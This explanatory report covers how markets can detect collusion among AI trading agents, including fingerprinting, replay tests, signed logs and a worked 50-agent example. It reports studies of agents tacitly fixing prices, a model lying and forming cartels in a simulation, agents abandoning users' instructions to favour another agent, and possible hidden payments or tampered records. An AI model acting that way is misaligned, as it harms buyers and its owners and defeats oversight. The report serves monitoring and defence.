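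*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes identifying agents partly by "fingerprints" of their algorithms and behavior. This might link a renamed agent to its old account, but it might also link unrelated agents. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents running on the same model started building a game at the same time. Eighteen independently gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Matching fingerprints may therefore show only that two agents run on the same model, not that they have the same owner.

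The owner is harder to replace than the agent. According to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), leading vendors of identity systems already register every agent and tie it to a verified person or organization. A market could then ban an owner and all of the owner's agents at once, though the owner could still return with a convincing false identity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends also giving each running copy of an agent its own ID. An investigator needs the copy's ID to tell which agent lost and the owner's ID to tell who gained.

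### Baselines that change with an update

A poker player rarely becomes much worse overnight, but an agent can if its owner switches to a cheaper model. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured the effect in a market where AI agents traded the real belongings of 69 employees. In two of the four runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold one person's broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair, so the people who lost out didn't notice.

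If an owner switched an agent from Opus to Haiku halfway through the year, the agent would start losing a little on most of its deals. A detector that compared the agent's results with its past results could mistake these losses for the start of a series of hidden payments.

New training can also change whether a model colludes, so finding no collusion in one version is weak evidence that the next version won't collude. Anderson describes Claude lying and forming illegal cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between businesses. Anthropic attributed this to training in business and in resisting hostile agents. The behavior disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8.

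A monitor can start a new baseline at every update, but a frequently updated agent may never build up enough history to reveal a small leak. If the developer has kept the old version, the monitor can instead run both versions on the same logged decisions, which would show how much of the change in the agent's behavior came from the update.

### Copies that act alike

In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold the same product. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. When they could not communicate directly, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

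Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this on a larger scale. Four sellers set prices for 200 rounds without communicating, and Lee repeated each market 20 times. The competitive price was 1.33, and the price that would maximize the sellers' combined profit was 2.05. Markets with four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured an average of 79% of the extra profit available from colluding. Copies of a small Gemini model captured 72%, and copies of a small DeepSeek model 24%. Copies of GPT-5-nano captured none, mostly because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying.

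Some of the matching prices in the study look more like shared habit than agreement. All 220 Gemini sellers opened at exactly 3.00, and all 220 Claude sellers at 2.50. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price stayed at 3.00. Each seller earned less than half of its competitive profit at that price, so a cartel would have no reason to keep it.

Cartels also usually need to punish members who undercut the others. After round 30, the Gemini and Claude sellers lowered their own prices in response to only about one in five new undercuts. But they had done so about half the time in the first 30 rounds, and they often wrote about cooperation or coordination in their notes. Lee warns that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. The sellers were also the providers' cheapest models with their reasoning turned down, so stronger models might behave differently.

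A one-way payment is harder to explain by similarity, because two copies with the same habits and information should treat each other alike. But one-way losses can arise between different models without collusion. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini tended to keep prices high while its rivals charged a few cents less and took more of the sales. DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. An investigator who saw only the profit figures might conclude that Gemini was deliberately giving up sales to the others.

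### Is matching behavior collusion?

Researchers disagree about whether copies that settle on the same high price are colluding. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarizes work by Fish and colleagues, who judge by the result and use the term "autonomous algorithmic collusion" when algorithms produce prices above the competitive level without any human design to collude. Rose and colleagues also disregard intent and consider only harmful actions, but they require the agents to communicate, explicitly or implicitly. The penny-matching sellers are a borderline case under that definition because a public price can serve as a message.

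A high price alone does not usually break competition law. In Britain, the main prohibition applies only if there is an agreement or a "concerted practice" between businesses, according to *AI and collusion* (2026) by the competition regulator, the CMA. However, the CMA may be able to remedy coordination through a market investigation without showing that the businesses had any understanding with each other.

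American law is unsettled on what counts as an agreement when algorithms learn to collude. Adam Cella, a lawyer for a congressional antitrust subcommittee, called this a "sticky situation" (MLex, 2026). Using the same software as a competitor may not be enough to establish an agreement. In December 2025, a federal appeals court refused to rehear a case in which customers accused Las Vegas hotels of fixing room rates through shared pricing software, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Mexico's competition authority is considering holding software providers liable for negligence if they fail to prevent collusion, even without proof of intent, according to Baker McKenzie's *Global antitrust enforcement priorities*.

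A monitor can avoid most of this dispute by deciding whether to stop the harm separately from whether to punish anyone. If two agents' prices cost buyers $10,000 a month, the buyers lose that amount whether or not the agents agreed on anything. That loss is enough reason for the market to change its rules or ask the owners to adjust their agents, but fines and bans require evidence of what the owners or agents knew.

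The remedy still depends on the cause. Blocking private messages may break up an agreement that depends on them, but it didn't stop Anthropic's sellers from matching prices. To find the cause, the monitor could change a rival's price in a logged prompt and rerun the agent. If the agent's price stays the same, habit is the likelier explanation, and the owner may need to change the model or its instructions. If the agent's price changes, it is responding to its rival. Honest competitors do that too, so the monitor would have to check whether the response keeps prices high.

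### Gains that never become money

Poker sites can examine a suspicious gain when a player tries to withdraw it. An agent's gain may never pass through such a checkpoint.

Agents that shared answers to their tasks on a public wiki gained a better chance of completing those tasks, not money, so a record of payments would not have revealed the sharing. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* counts about 18,000 posts.

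One of Anthropic's experiments came closer to a deliberate loss. Three copies of the same model each had instructions to convert the same program into a different programming language. In several runs with Claude Mythos 5, the agents agreed to a speed contest, and the losers then abandoned their own users' instructions and handed control of the program to the agent working in Rust. They gave up something their users wanted in favor of a particular agent, but they did so openly and after a contest, and the experiment didn't test whether the winner would return the favor.

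Other forms of payment are plausible but have not been demonstrated. In a test with limited bandwidth, Anthropic's agents sent 2.4 million job requests in one run and the system accepted only 117, so a place in the queue was valuable. An agent could pay a partner by holding back its own requests. Idowu and colleagues describe trust scores that would determine which agents get the most valuable work, and an agent could accept a bad deal to raise a partner's score. Anderson warns that if developers reward agents for their apparent contributions, the agents will have a reason to exaggerate them. Two partners could also take turns crediting each other.

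To look for such payments, a monitor needs a separate ledger for each resource. Suppose agent A overpays agent B by $40 in a month, and B gives A 10 hours of computing time worth $4 an hour. The money ledger shows a one-way loss, but

$40 − 10 × $4 = $0,

so the two have made an even trade. Their owners may or may not have allowed it. Training reward has no market price, so a monitor could only note that A's losses and B's favors tend to occur together.

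### Records that different companies hold

In the wheat futures case, each broker saw one side of the trades, but the exchange saw both. Agents that deal with each other directly may have no exchange between them to see both sides. The researchers who studied the wiki could read the agents' posts but not their reasoning, which only OpenAI had.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes that each organization keep a signed log of its agents' actions. Each entry records the agent, the model, the time, the tool used and a *hash* of the details (a short code computed from them). Each entry also includes the hash of the previous entry, so if someone later alters an entry, its hash will no longer match the one stored in the next entry.

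If the log covers a purchase, it can show which agent placed the order and which model the agent ran on. An investigator who gets a copy of the order from the seller can compute its hash and check that it matches the one in the buyer's log. But the entry doesn't contain the agent's prompt, so an investigator couldn't run a replay test from the log alone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends keeping much more, including messages between agents, intermediate results and relevant context. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) adds the agent's mandate and the version of the policy it was following, which would help show whether the owner had authorized a bad deal.

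These are mostly designs rather than common practice. *AI Identity*, an April 2026 review, found that no technical standard covered the whole process of delegating authority to an agent, and that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents.

Companies may also refuse to reveal their agents' identities to competitors. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* describes a national identity system in China that hides identities from every business involved and lets only a legally authorized body uncover them. That would protect trade secrets, but a market's own monitor might be unable to tell that two agents had the same owner.

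### Borrowing the measures used on people

Idowu and colleagues sort the measures that people use against collusion into five groups and propose a version of each for AI systems.

| Measure | Proposed version for AI agents | Difficulty with deliberate losses |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Lower rewards, fewer tools, exclusion from the market | The agent can return under a new name |
| Leniency | Immunity for the first agent to report | Agents may file false reports |
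| Monitoring | Full logs, overseer agents, random audits | Bad play looks like payment |
| Market design | Sealed offers, changing partners, a mix of models | Honest partners also lose useful contact |
| Governance | Independent oversight, rotation, staged release, a shutdown switch | Habits can survive rotation |

Idowu and colleagues acknowledge that their work is conceptual and that they haven't tested the full range of measures. Much of the experimental evidence for these measures concerns price collusion. For example, they cite a 2024 experiment by Chica and colleagues in which a penalty for charging more than the market average nearly eliminated collusion among simple learning programs. A high price is easy to penalize because anyone can see it, but penalizing every loss to another agent would punish bad negotiators along with colluders and could teach the colluders to hide their losses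 better.

Leniency relies on an insider who knows about the scheme and can prove it. An agent that has only learned a profitable habit may have nothing to confess. Idowu and colleagues also warn that two agents could take turns colluding and reporting each other to collect the reward. Offering leniency to the owners seems more practical. The CMA already offers it to businesses that have exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm, and pays informants up to £250,000 for reporting a cartel. When an agent loses on purpose, its owner also has a financial reason to report the collusion, unless the owner arranged the payments.

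The evidence on mixing models is inconsistent. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that prices were 22% above the competitive level when the agents were alike, 10% when some agents were more patient than others, and 7% when they had access to different data. Mixing larger and smaller models didn't help, because they settled into the roles of leader and follower.

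In Lee's markets, two Gemini and two Claude sellers captured 92% of the extra profit available from colluding, compared with an average of 76% when each model had a market to itself. With one seller from each of the four providers, the figure was 2%, compared with an average of 40% for the same models in separate markets. Neither difference was statistically significant after a correction for testing seven mixtures. Agrawal and colleagues also found that mixed groups of sellers were not always less likely to collude. A market operator therefore can't assume that mixing models is enough to prevent collusion.

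Rules against collusion need enforcement. The CMA suggests that businesses consider explicitly instructing their pricing models not to collude. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested such a ban in simulated markets. According to Lee's summary, the ban had no effect when it appeared only in the prompt, while an outside enforcement system reduced collusion.

Cahyono's agents often stayed lenient with a new partner, so a market that rotates partners may also need to clear the agents' memories.

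Random matching is more promising against deliberate losses than against high prices, because a payment has to reach a chosen recipient. Idowu and colleagues suggest changing agents' names regularly so that partners can't find each other, but this conflicts with the proposal for sanctions, which require lasting names. A market could use both by giving agents temporary public names and keeping a permanent record of their owners that only the monitor can see.

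### Fifty purchasing agents

Suppose 50 companies each use an AI agent to buy packaging and resell their surplus in a shared market. Over three months, one agent, Lark, buys 40 pallets of boxes from another, Heron, at an average of $112 each. Other agents paid an average of $100 for the same boxes on the same days. The market's ledger therefore shows that Lark overpaid Heron by

40 × ($112 − $100) = $480.

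If prices in single deals have a standard deviation of $15, the average over 40 deals has a standard error of $15/√40, or about $2.37. The $12 overpayment is about five times that, so luck is a poor explanation even with 2,450 possible buyer-seller pairs.

The next step is to compare other buyers and sellers. The market's records include each agent's model, so the monitor can check whether an agent's model explains its loss.

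| Buyer | Average overpayment to Heron | Average overpayment to other sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Lark | $12 | $3 |
| Other buyers on Lark's model | $7 | $3 |
| Buyers on other models | $1 | −$1 |

Lark's model is a weak negotiator and Heron is especially good at exploiting it, which accounts for $7 of the $12 gap per pallet. The remaining $5, or $200 in total, is specific to Lark and Heron. But $5 is only 2.1 standard errors, and about one honest pair in 57 would show a gap that large by luck. Among 300 honest pairs trading this often, about five would, so an alarm that looked very strong in the ledger is now fairly weak.

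The monitor can already warn Lark's company, which might set a maximum price or require a second quote. Either step would limit the loss whether the cause is a weak model, an honest preference or a payment. It would be too early to punish Heron's owner.

A replay needs Lark's prompts, which only Lark's company has. The company takes every negotiation with Heron, including those that ended without a sale, and reruns Lark's reply to Heron's last offer. Lark accepts in 70% of runs when the seller's name is Heron and in 30% when it is a stranger's. Lark therefore treats Heron differently, but the result doesn't show why. The test covers only Lark, since Heron belongs to another company.

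To narrow down the cause, the company can also run Denamganaï's outsider, a fresh copy without Lark's private instructions or notes. If the copy also favors Heron, the preference comes from the model itself or from public information such as Heron's ratings, not from a private arrangement. If the copy instead accepts, say, 30% of offers from each seller, the cause must be in Lark's instructions or notes, and the company can remove them one at a time to find it.

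Suppose it turns out to be a note that Heron has never delivered late. Other sellers are late one time in ten, and each late pallet costs Lark's company $50. Heron's reliability is then worth 0.1 × $50 = $5 a pallet, which equals the part of the overpayment that the model didn't explain. Lark looked generous because the ledger left out the cost of late deliveries.

Different notes would point to different causes.

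| Possible cause | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Heron is more reliable | Delivery records |
| Heron orders for both companies and charges Lark for freight | The joint order and the freight bill |
| Lark's company prefers Heron as a supplier | The company's list of approved suppliers |
| Lark overrates Heron because of one good early deal | A replay without that deal in the notes |
| Heron repays Lark outside the market | Heron's records of ratings, computing time and other deals |

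Only the last of these would be a payment arrangement. The joint order is ordinary cooperation, and *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) classes combined purchases as neutral as long as they don't reduce consumers' choice.

If Lark wrote "accept Heron's price, and it will return the favor" in its notes, Lark's company has much stronger evidence. But Heron may have planted the idea in one of its messages without intending to repay. Lark's company would then be a victim rather than a partner. Heron's messages and records would help settle this, and the monitor may need a contract or a court order to get them.

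The replay also depends on getting the prompts the agents actually used. If Lark's company wanted to pay Heron's owner, it could delete the incriminating instruction before handing over the files. A market could guard against this by requiring each agent to submit a hash of its full prompt with every order. The hash wouldn't reveal the company's private instructions, but the market could later use it to check that the company hadn't changed them.
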